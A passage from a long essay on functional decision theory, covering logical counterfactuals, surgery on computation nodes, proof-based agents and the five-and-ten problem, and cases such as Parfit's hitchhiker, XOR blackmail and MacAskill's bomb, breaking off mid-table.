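Knowing the order of two facts doesn't always tell us how to intervene on one of them. Suppose two bits are 00 and we want the second to be 1. We could keep the first bit and let the bits differ, which gives 01, or keep them matching and change the first bit too, which gives 11. Pearl's surgery would give 01, but in a factored set whose factors are the first bit and whether the bits match, both changes are possible. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if fixing its value also fixes every factor in its history. The first bit is counterfactable,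 but the second is not. The choice between 01 and 11 doesn't affect anything that depends only on the second bit, such as a copy of it.

The claim C, "A and B", isn't counterfactable either. If both digits are even and we suppose that C is false, we could make either digit odd, or both. Pearl's surgery would change C and leave both digits even, so C would no longer mean "A and B".

A sceptic can go further and deny that independence ever settles what an intervention would do. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) uses "causal spaces", which have one probability distribution for what people observe and separate distributions for what would happen after each intervention. The framework requires only that intervening on nothing changes nothing and that a variable takes the value it is set to. In one of the paper's examples, all eight combinations of three binary variables are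 equally likely, so observation shows no dependence. Intervening on the first variable could change the third or have no effect on it, and the observed distribution is compatible with both. An experiment can decide between these possibilities for physical variables, but the sceptic can say that nothing could do so for mathematical facts.

*Operationalizing FDT* replies in its footnotes that its author cares about causality only for the rules of conditional independence it provides, and thinks these rules are enough to make logical causality usable. The biggest obstacle, according to the post, is that different graphs can fit the same probabilities. But real causal graphs contain many variables, so if X doesn't cause Y, some further variable will probably reveal this.

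For example, if the only variables are fire and smoke, the arrow between them could point either way. Adding a smoke machine that someone switches on independently of any fire settles the direction. Fires are equally common whether the machine is on or off, but if there is smoke, learning that the machine is on makes a fire less likely. Smoke is therefore a collider, with arrows running to it from both fire and the machine.

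Extra variables can also help with the calculators. Suppose that each display sometimes jams and goes blank. If the display in Mongolia affected the one on Neptune, jams in Mongolia should change what we expect to see on Neptune. They don't, and jams on Neptune don't change what we expect to see in Mongolia either. The remaining explanation for the correlation between the displays is a common parent, as in Yudkowsky's graph.

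But jams are physical events that vary independently of the product. Nothing can jam between two purely mathematical facts, so any extra variables have to be other mathematical facts. These sometimes help, as B helps to show that C depends on A, but they don't help in the "exactly one" case. For some pairs, no direction seems right. Anyone who knows 678 × 987 also knows 678 × 987 + 1, and vice versa. In a factored set the two facts have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other. Yudkowsky's single node for provably equivalent computations avoids the question in such cases. The problem is harder when a predictor reasons about the agent only in general terms, because the facts about the predictor's output and the agent's output are different, and nobody has a reliable way to find the factors that would put them in order.

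## Supposing an output that the computation does not have

Even if someone had settled the direction of every arrow, an agent following FDT would still have to suppose something impossible. Her decision function has only one output for her inputs, so if she compares five acts, at least four of her hypotheticals give the function an output it doesn't have. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. "If 6 × 9 were 42, then 6 × 9 + 1 would be 43" sounds sensible, but it is hard to say what makes it so.

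### Changing a product

The product of 678 and 987 is 669186. In Yudkowsky's graph of the two calculators, surgery can set the computation node O_P to 669168 instead, and both working displays then show that number. Would 987 × 678 and 678 × 986 + 678 also equal 669168?

Arithmetic can't settle this, because we can prove any answer from a false equation. Someone who accepts that 678 × 987 = 669168 and keeps the ordinary facts of arithmetic can subtract this value from the correct one, 669186, to get 18 = 0, and then prove any equation.

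The answers have to come from the graph. If 987 × 678 has its own node with no arrow from O_P, its value stays at 669186. Under Yudkowsky's rule, provably equal computations share a node, so both expressions change along with 678 × 987.

The second expression is then a problem. Since 678 × 986 is 668508, adding 678 should give 669186. To get 669168, either the addition must be wrong or 678 × 986 must be 668490. If 678 × 986 is 668490, then 678 × 985 must also be 18 too low, and so must every smaller multiple, down to 678 × 1 = 660 and 678 × 0 = −18.

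A modeller can stop the change from spreading by leaving the next fact out of the graph. Surgery on a graph without loops never makes its equations contradict one another, because it deletes one equation and the rest still give each variable exactly one value. A contradiction appears only when someone brings in a fact that the graph omits. For example, a woman who notices that 8 × 7 ends in 6 can still suppose that the product is 669168 if she draws the last digit as a parent of O_P, because surgery cuts that arrow. She contradicts herself if she instead treats the last digit as a fact that holds in every hypothetical.

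None of this matters to someone who only wants to know what the calculators would show. Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know what the prediction would be if she took both boxes, and can ignore what would happen to the arithmetic behind her decision. But she still needs a way to tell which facts she can ignore.

### Editing a program

Programmers can suppose a false result by replacing part of a program with a constant and running it. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* builds a theory of causal models on this idea. The program simulates a situation, and an intervention holds some of the program's variables at chosen values during the run.

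Suppose a program's multiplication routine uses repeated addition, so that it finds 678 × 987 by finding 678 × 986 and then adding 678. A programmer could change the result on one line of the program, or change the routine so that it returns 669168 whenever it multiplies 678 by 987. She could also make the second change to a version of the routine that always puts the smaller number first.

| | 678 × 987 | 987 × 678 | 678 × 986 + 678 | 678 × 988 |
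|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 669186 | 669186 | 669186 | 669864 |
| One line edited | 669168 | 669186 | 669186 | 669864 |
| Routine edited | 669168 | 669186 | 669186 | 669846 |
| Routine edited, smaller number first | 669168 | 669168 | 669186 | 669846 |

Each edit has definite consequences because a program performs its steps in some order. In this program, 678 × 988 depends on 678 × 987, which depends on 678 × 986. But this order comes from how someone wrote the program, and multiplication has no such order. The two versions of the routine print the same products until someone edits them.

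In Newcomb's problem, this method gives an agent advice that depends on how the predictor is programmed. If the predictor's program calls the agent's decision routine, editing the routine changes the prediction, so the advice is to take one box. If the predictor instead uses a shortcut that always gives the same answer as the routine, the edit doesn't change the prediction, and the advice is to take both. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein find no general account of how changing the output of the agent's program would affect programs that correlate with it but don't refer to it.

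Program edits also violate some basic principles that hold for structural equations, as Ibeling and Icard found in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*. In Pearl's models, for example, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway makes no difference. Now take a program with three switches, A, B and C, all off at the start. If A is on, the program checks B, turns C on if B is off, and then turns B on. When we hold A on, both B and C end up on. When we hold both A and B on, C stays off, because B is already on when the program checks it. Ibeling and Icard consider this flexibility useful for modelling some intuitive examples. For an agent who wants to know what depends on her decision, it is another way the order of two lines of code can change the answer.

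### An operator for sentences

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a method that didn't need a graph. In place of Pearl's do-operator, they wanted a "true" operator that could take any sentence of logic or mathematics and return the agent's probabilities for a scenario in which that sentence is true. FDT's rule would then be

FDT\*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

with no G in it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it isn't clear how to define such an operator. A definition would have to determine what else changes when we make a false sentence true, for instance whether 987 × 678 changes along with 678 × 987. They therefore fall back on a given graph and Pearl's operator. This makes the rule precise, but whoever draws the graph has to supply the answers that the "true" operator was meant to provide.

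They also consider a way to avoid impossible suppositions. An agent could ask what would happen if she made her decisions with a different function, which is possible. She would work out how well she would do with each function on a list, then imitate the best. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor predicts the function she actually uses, so imagining that she uses another one leaves the prediction unchanged. To change it, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts her real function treats it as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the supposition she wanted to avoid.

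Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a prediction of her act would change if her function had a different output. People can often tell when someone is predicting them and take it into account. These points are a good reason to expect workable rules of thumb, but they are weaker evidence that an exact definition exists, because the mathematicians don't know which of their suppositions is impossible, while an agent may know what she is going to do.

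### Impossible, but not yet known to be

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper centers on that difference. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, people could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Anyone who knows the proof can derive a contradiction from that supposition, and therefore any conclusion at all.

In Yudkowsky's view, an agent should never imagine a world she can see is inconsistent. A causal agent breaks this rule in Newcomb's problem when he imagines choosing differently from the predictor's exact copy of him. A timeless agent imagines that she and her copy both take two boxes. If she is going to take one, this is just as impossible, but she hasn't found that out yet. Similarly, someone may imagine that both calculators show 669168 until she notices that the last digit is wrong.

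The rule would leave an agent with nothing to compare once she knew her own decision. Yudkowsky replies that she doesn't know it as a logical fact as long as she admits even a tiny possibility that further thought will change her mind. That is plausible for a person, but less so for a program that can read its own code and prove what it will do.

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests that an agent who knows too much should imagine having forgotten some of what she knows. If her decision function f returns a, and she wants to know what would happen if it returned b, she looks for a similar function f′ that returns b. She then replaces f with f′ in herself and in everything linked to her by subjunctive dependence. The resulting world is consistent because f′ does return b. Leong doesn't specify how similar f′ must be to f, and the method assumes that the agent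 already knows which systems to change. If no choice of what to forget gives her consistent alternatives, Leong concludes that the agent doesn't face a decision problem.

Yudkowsky admits that observation can't refute EDT, CDT or TDT, because they disagree about the consequences of decisions that nobody makes. He still invites the causal agent to take only box B "just one time for curiosity" and see that it is full. The causal theorist can propose another test, in which a force that the predictor couldn't foresee presses the one-box button for an agent who would have taken both boxes. Box B would then be empty. The predictor foresees the agent's curiosity but not the force, so each side has chosen a test that fits its own way of imagining a different act, and neither test settles the dispute.

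### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a way to choose without drawing a graph. They treat the agent as a program A() and her whole environment as a larger program E() that contains A(). The output of A() is an act, and the output of E() is an outcome. The agent looks for proofs of

A() = a → E() = o

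in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. She starts with the best outcome and checks, for each act, whether there is a proof that the act leads to it. She performs the first act for which there is one. If there is none, she moves on to the next-best outcome.

Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Each program first looks for a proof that some act gives it 3. It doesn't find one, because its opponent always does the same as it does. It then looks for a proof that some act gives it 2. It finds a proof that cooperating does, so it cooperates.

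This approach removes the need to find the agent's copies in the environment, give them a shared node and decide which way the arrows run. If the opponent's code is equivalent to the agent's but written in another programming language, a proof can use that equivalence without anyone pointing it out.

The agent would need a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that determines whether a search will ever succeed, because no ordinary program can tell in every case whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, and a practical program can come later. They are more concerned that the method needs a proof of a definite outcome. It therefore can't weigh probabilities, and it may fail when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

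Being able to prove things about an opponent can even be a disadvantage. In a game that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* takes from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person expects the agent to predict whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The agent proves that the person writes 9 and writes 1, so the person gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

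The main weakness is the arrow in the formula. In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Suppose a program can return High, Med or Low, which lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its code just returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. Someone using the proof search to advise this program would recommend Med if they considered it before High. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks whether such a program is complex enough to count as an agent, or whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be one too.

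The error can't occur when the program runs the proof search on itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't perform some act. It would then also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. The agent would have to perform that act, which would contradict the proof, or perform another act that provably leads to the best outcome, and so get that outcome. So either she gets the best outcome, or there is no act that she provably avoids and every proof she finds describes a real consequence. Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, and note that it doesn't rule out the error for the program that always returns Low.

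### Five dollars or ten

A simpler agent shows how much the order of the search matters. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It spends a long but limited time looking for a proof that gives a payoff for each act. If it finds a proof in which taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, it takes the $5, even though the design looks safe.

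Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent has time to find. By its own rule, it then takes the $5.
2. In that case it gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, simply because its "if" clause is false.
3. Anyone who can read the agent's code can follow these steps, so Peano arithmetic proves that if S has such a proof, S is true.
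4. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever Peano arithmetic proves that a sentence is true if it is provable, it also proves the sentence. A version of the theorem covers proofs of limited length. So there is a proof of S, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

People call the proof "spurious", although it contains no mistake and S is true. The agent is wrong to treat "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" as a description of what taking the $10 would cause.

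Soares and Fallenstein's agent takes the $10. It looks for a way to get $10 before it considers any worse outcome, and there is a straightforward proof that taking the $10 leads to $10. A proof that taking the $5 leads to $10 would require a proof that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the previous argument rules that out. The agent never evaluates how bad the other act would be, so a sentence like S can't keep it from taking the $10.

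In another repair, the agent performs any act that it proves it won't perform. Decision theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the axioms are consistent, no such proof can exist, so the agent can't derive false promises or threats from one. Chris_Leong regards this as a trick that lets an agent behave as if it had forgotten something. In Leong's own solution, the agent forgets that it tries to maximise its payoff. It remembers only that it takes the $5 with some unknown probability p, so both acts remain possible and it can easily compare them.

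### Conditioning on the act

To deal with chance, an agent needs probabilities in place of the implications used in proof search. Soares and Fallenstein considered conditioning on A() = a, but anyone who knows all the consequences of the code assigns probability zero to every act the agent doesn't perform. They asked which laws of logic fail in a scenario where the agent does perform such an act, and what else changes as a result, but doubted that these questions have answers. Logical induction, which appeared the following year, offers a way to try conditioning, because its prices for undecided sentences are usually above zero.

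The agent would divide the price of "I take the $10 and get $10" by the price of "I take the $10". Suppose these prices are a hundredth of a cent and a tenth of a cent. Taking the $10 then seems to have only a 10% chance of paying $10. If it otherwise pays nothing, it seems to be worth about $1, so the agent takes the $5. Both sentences turn out false and both shares become worthless, so a trader who knew better could have gained only a fraction of a cent. If the two prices shrink fast enough from day to day, such traders can gain only a bounded total. The market then still meets the definition of a logical inductor while the agent keeps taking the $5.

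An agent can prevent this by exploring, which means occasionally doing something other than what it decided. It then sometimes takes the $10, so traders can profit by correcting the price. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that deliberately making an agent uncertain of its act is unsatisfactory, because the act then becomes evidence about whatever caused it.

Exploration also changes the answer in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the twins have learned that their shared function outputs "defect", and that each independently does the opposite 1% of the time. If one twin cooperates, she must be exploring, and the other has only a 1% chance of doing the same. Cooperating is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and defecting is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The $1,000 difference is the same advantage that defecting has under CDT. If the twins always explored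 together, conditioning on the act would favour cooperation. The conclusion therefore depends on how the exploration was programmed, which the original problem doesn't mention.

Conditioning on the function's output would preserve the link between the twins. But that output never varies no matter how much the twins explore, so the price of the output they reject can still fall to zero.

### Philosophers on impossible suppositions

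On the traditional account of conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "If A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional counts as true whatever B is. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate this with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On the traditional account, it is true that if Hobbes had succeeded, we would have been surprised, and also true that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered.

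This account can't rank acts, because for every output that her function doesn't have, an agent could truly say both that it would make her rich and that it would ruin her. Timothy Williamson nevertheless defends the account, partly because it keeps the logic of conditionals strong. *The counterpossibles of science* attributes the apparent differences between such sentences to a habit of reasoning from the "if" clause to the conclusion while disregarding the impossibility. FDT could still work even if Williamson is right, because an agent could rank her acts by such a habit without believing that the resulting conditionals are truer than their rivals. She would still need a reason to trust one such habit over another.

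Daniel Nolan and others add impossible worlds to the possible ones. *Semantics for Counterpossibles* gives an example about the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who distrusted the law that every statement is either true or false. The example is the conditional that if the law had a counterexample, Brouwer would have been right. Some impossible worlds contain a counterexample, and of these, the ones where Brouwer keeps his actual opinions are more similar to ours than the ones where he doesn't. The conditional is therefore true for a substantive reason.

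For a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, there are now impossible worlds in which her function returns "cooperate" for both players and others in which it returns "cooperate" only for her. The first kind differs from the actual world in two places, while the second differs in only one but gives the same function two outputs. FDT requires the first kind to be more similar to the actual world. Nolan's condition doesn't settle which is more similar, because it says only that any possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one.

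Huang and Wen divide the impossible worlds further, into those that break the laws of logic and those that obey them but violate the nature of things, such as a world in which gold has atomic number 50. Someone who imagines such gold can still use ordinary logic to infer that it would be a metal. They don't discuss false products, but "678 × 987 = 669168" isn't by itself a contradiction in the propositional logic they start from, so it could hold in a world of the second kind, and an agent could still reason normally about it. Some axiom or other fact of arithmetic would also have to fail there, and their logic doesn't determine which. It assumes a "selection function" that picks out the relevant worlds for each supposition, much as FDT assumes a graph.

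Scientists seem to use nontrivial counterpossibles. Matthias Jenny argued in 2018 that computability theory depends on them. No program can decide which sentences of first-order logic are valid. If one could, a program could also decide which programs halt, but it still couldn't decide every question of arithmetic. Mathematicians give this an exact meaning by imagining a program that can consult an oracle for validity, then proving what the program could and couldn't do. An oracle resembles the edited multiplication routine, except that its answers are correct. The supposition changes what a machine can do without changing any mathematical fact, whereas FDT has to change the value of a function. *The counterpossibles of science* also disputes Jenny's conclusion, arguing that the same habit of ignoring the impossibility explains how mathematicians reason here.

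In 2017, Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley made a proposal about mathematical explanation that came closer to what FDT needs. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years, and biologists have suggested that a prime-numbered cycle helps them avoid predators with shorter cycles. To show that the mathematics makes a difference, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley suppose that 13 also has the factors 2 and 6. They keep as much of the rest of arithmetic as they can without contradiction, then carry the change over to the cicadas' life cycles, which have the same structure as the numbers. A 13-year cycle would then no longer protect the insects.

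This is surgery on a mathematical fact with effects in the physical world, as in Yudkowsky's graph. An agent can follow the same procedure by changing the output, keeping everything else that can stay, and carrying the change to whatever matches the function. But keeping as much as possible doesn't always determine where the change occurs. If the supposed value of 678 × 987 is 18 too low, the error could be in 678 × 986 or in the addition of the last 678. Either choice may do in an explanation of cicadas, but in a decision it can determine whether the prediction changes.

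### Avoiding or reinterpreting the impossible

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. The sentence "My decision algorithm returns 'one box'" can be about the particular function that an agent uses, whose output couldn't have been different. It can also be about whichever algorithm she uses, and then it is only contingently true or false, because she could have used another. Kocurek thinks the second reading suits people better, because they rarely know what their own algorithm is. The first reading suits an agent who is certain which function she runs and would still be certain of it in the hypothetical, as an artificial agent with access to its source code might be.

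According to Kocurek, the second reading is arguably enough to yield FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Kocurek's cases don't include the twin prisoner's dilemma, which is less favourable to this reading. If an agent supposes that she uses some algorithm that cooperates, that algorithm may differ from her twin's, and her twin may still defect. To rule this out, she has to suppose that both algorithms change together, which again requires knowing which algorithms are linked.

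Kocurek also answers Schwarz's objection that impossible suppositions could break the laws of probability. If someone supposes "A and not A", both A and "not A" seem to get probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's word "not" from the theorist's. Under the supposition, the agent's word has a different meaning, and the theorist's probabilities over the possible meanings remain consistent. Similarly, someone who supposes that 678 × 987 is 669168 could be taking "×" to mean something slightly different from multiplication.

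The laws of probability then still hold, but many operations give 669168 for 678 and 987, and they give different results for 987 and 678. Kocurek acknowledges that people consider only a few reasonable reinterpretations, and doubts that any one ordering or graph works in every case. Artificial agents might learn by trial which graphs earn them the most. This would be a practical way to choose, though a causal theorist would object that in Newcomb's problem this method rewards the agent for being irrational.

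### Determinism and ordinary acts

CDT has a related problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. The laws and the initial state of the universe then allow only one act. If an agent had done something else, either a law would have failed or the initial state would have been different, but intuitively a person can't bring about either by taking a different box.

*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses a 2023 theory in which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses structural equations to try to respect both intuitions. Suppose somebody could bet that the actual laws fail, but doesn't. Let B be 1 if he bets, M be 1 if the laws fail, and W be 1 if he wins, so that W = B × M. In reality B and M are both 0. Surgery that sets B to 1 leaves M at 0, so if he had bet, the laws would still have held and he would have lost. A second model, which replaces M with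 a variable for the initial state, likewise implies that the initial state would have been the same.

The two models can't be combined, because Gallow requires that the variables in a model can take any combination of values, and the actual laws and initial state together imply that he doesn't bet. The theory therefore implies that if he had bet, the laws would have held, and that if he had bet, the initial state would have been the same, but not that both would have been true together. The post objects that he should then accept a bet on the laws and another on the initial state, but would get no advice about a single bet on both.

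The woman who sets 678 × 987 to 669168 avoids contradiction in the same way, by leaving 678 × 986 out of her graph. CDT's ordinary use of surgery therefore also depends on leaving things out. However, a causal theorist who gives up one of the two intuitions can imagine a consistent world with a slightly different past or a small exception to the laws. No change to the past or the laws of physics would give a consistent world in which 678 × 987 is 669168.

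## Observations that depend on the decision

In an ordinary causal graph, an agent never sees the effects of an act before choosing it, because effects come after their causes. But the effects of a computation node can lie in the past. If a predictor worked out yesterday what her decision function would return, she may have seen the results before she chooses.

*Operationalizing FDT* points out that surgery can mean two operations when an agent has already observed something downstream of the node she controls. She could cut the arrows into the node and condition on its new value, while keeping everything she has observed. Or she could cut the arrows, forget her observations downstream of the node, and then condition. The two operations agree for a physical act, since she hasn't yet seen anything downstream of it, but they can lead to opposite choices for a decision computation.

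### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known case. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is in the city?

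A CDT agent doesn't pay, because she is already safe and paying would cost her $1,000. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows she is in the city, so paying would only be evidence that she ends up $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. They lose an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

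Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B if it saw both boxes full. An agent who sees both boxes full can take box B alone for $1,000,000 or both boxes for $1,001,000. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, while an FDT agent takes only box B.

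Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two problems equivalent, yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. They suspect that the wording is responsible, since one story is about a painful death and a debt to someone who saved a life, while the other is about a visible pile of money. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording can't settle the matter. That is fair, but it applies equally to the intuition that the agent should pay the driver.

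### Changing the node instead of conditioning

An FDT agent's graph for the transparent boxes has one node for what her function returns if she sees a full box B, and another for what it returns if she sees an empty one. Call them F_full and F_empty. F_full has an arrow to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and that determines which node controls her act:

ACT = F_full if box B is full, and F_empty if box B is empty

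An FDT agent uses what she sees to pick the node for her intervention and doesn't condition on it, so on seeing a full box she intervenes on F_full. On seeing an empty box, she would intervene on F_empty, which has no arrow to the prediction, and she would take both boxes for $1,000. The two settings of F_full are therefore worth

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

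When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that box B would probably have been empty, even though she is looking at the money. (For this problem, Yudkowsky and Soares print a formula that includes the observation of a full box, but their calculation leaves the observation out, as FDT's general rule requires. With it, taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000.)

This can look like ignoring evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that she would take the avocado if she chose by her earlier probabilities. Abram Demski replied that her choice can depend on what she has learned. The node for "I have found that I prefer hummus" controls her choice only in cases where she does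 prefer hummus, so even by her earlier probabilities she should set that node to "hummus".

Demski's reply works whenever the observation doesn't depend on the decision, because changing the node then ranks the acts in the same order as conditioning would. In the problems with the driver and the transparent boxes, the observation does depend on the decision.

### Four kinds of surgery

*Operationalizing FDT* treats cutting and forgetting as separate choices, which gives four possible operators. In the post's version of the hitchhiker problem, rescue is worth 1,000 units of utility and paying reduces utility by 1 unit. The agent controls the node "Does my algorithm pay?", and whether she gets to town depends on it. Suppose the driver has a tiny chance of error, so an agent who doesn't pay might still find herself in town.

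| Arrows into the node | Knowledge of being in town | Value of paying | Value of not paying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Keep | 999 | 1,000 | Doesn't pay |
| Cut | Forget | about 999 | about 0 | Pays |
| Leave | Keep | 999 | 1,000 | Doesn't pay |
| Leave | Forget | about 999 | about 0 | Pays |

EDT keeps both the arrows into the node and the knowledge, while the post's provisional version of FDT cuts those arrows and forgets the knowledge. In this problem, only the forgetting makes a difference, because nothing upstream of the node affects the outcome.

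An agent who forgets that she is in town can still decide what to do there, because the node already stands for what her algorithm does once she arrives. In the same way, F_full stands for what the algorithm does when the agent sees a full box.

### A letter about termites

In the hitchhiker problem, EDT and CDT give the same advice. Soares and Levinstein use a case called XOR blackmail, in which EDT gives different advice from both CDT and FDT. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if she has no termites and will pay, or if she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this.

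| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 |

If one house in ten has termites, agents who would pay lose $100,900 on average and agents who would refuse lose $100,000. Being willing to pay only changes which homeowners receive the letter and doesn't get rid of any termites.

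An EDT agent pays anyway. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. In the smoking lesion problem, defenders of EDT can say that the agent already gets the bad news from her urge to smoke. That defence doesn't help here, because an agent who knows everything about her own desires would still pay.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because surgery on her act does not change the probability of termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but when she supposes that her function returns "pay", she allows that the predictor might not have sent the letter. The probability of termites stays at 10% in both of her hypotheticals, so paying gains her nothing.

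Her reasoning depends on not conditioning on the letter. In her graph, the letter is a collider, with one arrow from her decision function and another from the termites. Her decision and the termites are independent until she conditions on the letter, just as a fire and a smoke machine are independent until someone sees smoke. If she cut the arrows into her decision node but still conditioned on the letter, she would pay, as an EDT agent does.

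In the logical version of the case, a woman has a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Forgetting the observations downstream of her decision doesn't break the connection between burning the money and surviving, so she keeps the money only if she also cuts the arrows into her decision.

The post mentions that she may also have a reason to keep the money because, before finding the proof, she would have wanted to commit to keeping it. It also notes that an agent who forgets without cutting seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents because she sees her choice as evidence about theirs. Readers who approve of such cooperation therefore have a reason not to cut.

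### Counting the same copies twice

An FDT agent who has copies can still bet badly even if she forgets what she has observed downstream of her decision. *Operationalizing FDT* illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, she may accept a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads.

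Under the self-indication assumption, a popular view, waking up is evidence for tails because more wakings happen on tails, so her probability for tails rises to 2/3. An FDT agent also knows that her decision function controls the bet at every waking, so on tails she would win twice. She values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33 and accepts it. But the coin is fair, so she loses an average of 50 cents per experiment (1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50).

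She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the winnings, so she accepts bets on tails at odds of up to 4 to 1, when the right limit is 2 to 1. An EDT agent makes the same mistake, but a CDT agent who updates in this way doesn't, because she counts only the bet she is making now.

The post's remedy is that an FDT agent should never update her probabilities on observations. The woman then keeps her probability of tails at 1/2, takes both bets into account, and correctly turns this one down. She can still respond to what she sees by choosing a different node, as in the sandwich example.

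But the remedy also requires her to separate what she works out from what she observes. It lets her become sure of the product of 678 and 987 if she multiplies them in her head, but not if she reads the answer off a calculator, although both methods are physical processes that could go wrong. The post calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" but offers no better one. One commenter wondered why giving up updates should count as a drawback, since probabilities may be only a rough tool for making decisions.

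The remedy also reduces the role of the graph. In the hitchhiker problem, an agent who never updates on being in town has no observation to forget, so even an EDT agent who adopts this rule will pay the driver. She still differs from an FDT agent in whether she cuts the arrows into her decision. The post's author is undecided between the two and wants a theory that gives the correct answer for the correct reason.

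### A digit that does not depend on the decision

The post's version of FDT also refuses to pay in logical counterfactual mugging. In an example with invented stakes, a reliable predictor looks up a far-off digit of pi. If the digit is odd, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $100 had it been even. If it is even, he asks her for the $100. She has calculated the digit herself and knows it is even.

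If the predictor had tossed a coin instead, an agent who never updates on observations would pay. She would keep the probability of each side at 1/2, so being willing to pay would have an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. But she can still learn from her own calculations under the rule against updating. The digit isn't downstream of her decision, so surgery doesn't make her forget it. She is certain that it is even, so paying only loses her $100.

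She will pay only if she has separately committed to act on the probabilities she had before she did the calculation. Followers of CDT and EDT need the same commitment. A better graph wouldn't help, because everybody agrees the digit doesn't depend on her. The question is whether a rational agent should act as if she still didn't know the digit.

### The bomb

MacAskill's main challenge to FDT's advice is a case in which following it kills the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Taking the left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the predictor expected her to take the right one. The predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, wrote in a note that she had predicted "right" and therefore planted the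 bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what she did or predict her again.

According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left box. Let L be the value of her life in dollars. Her two possible policies for what to do on seeing a bomb look very different before and after she sees one:

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Expected loss before looking | Loss after seeing the bomb |
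|---|---|---|
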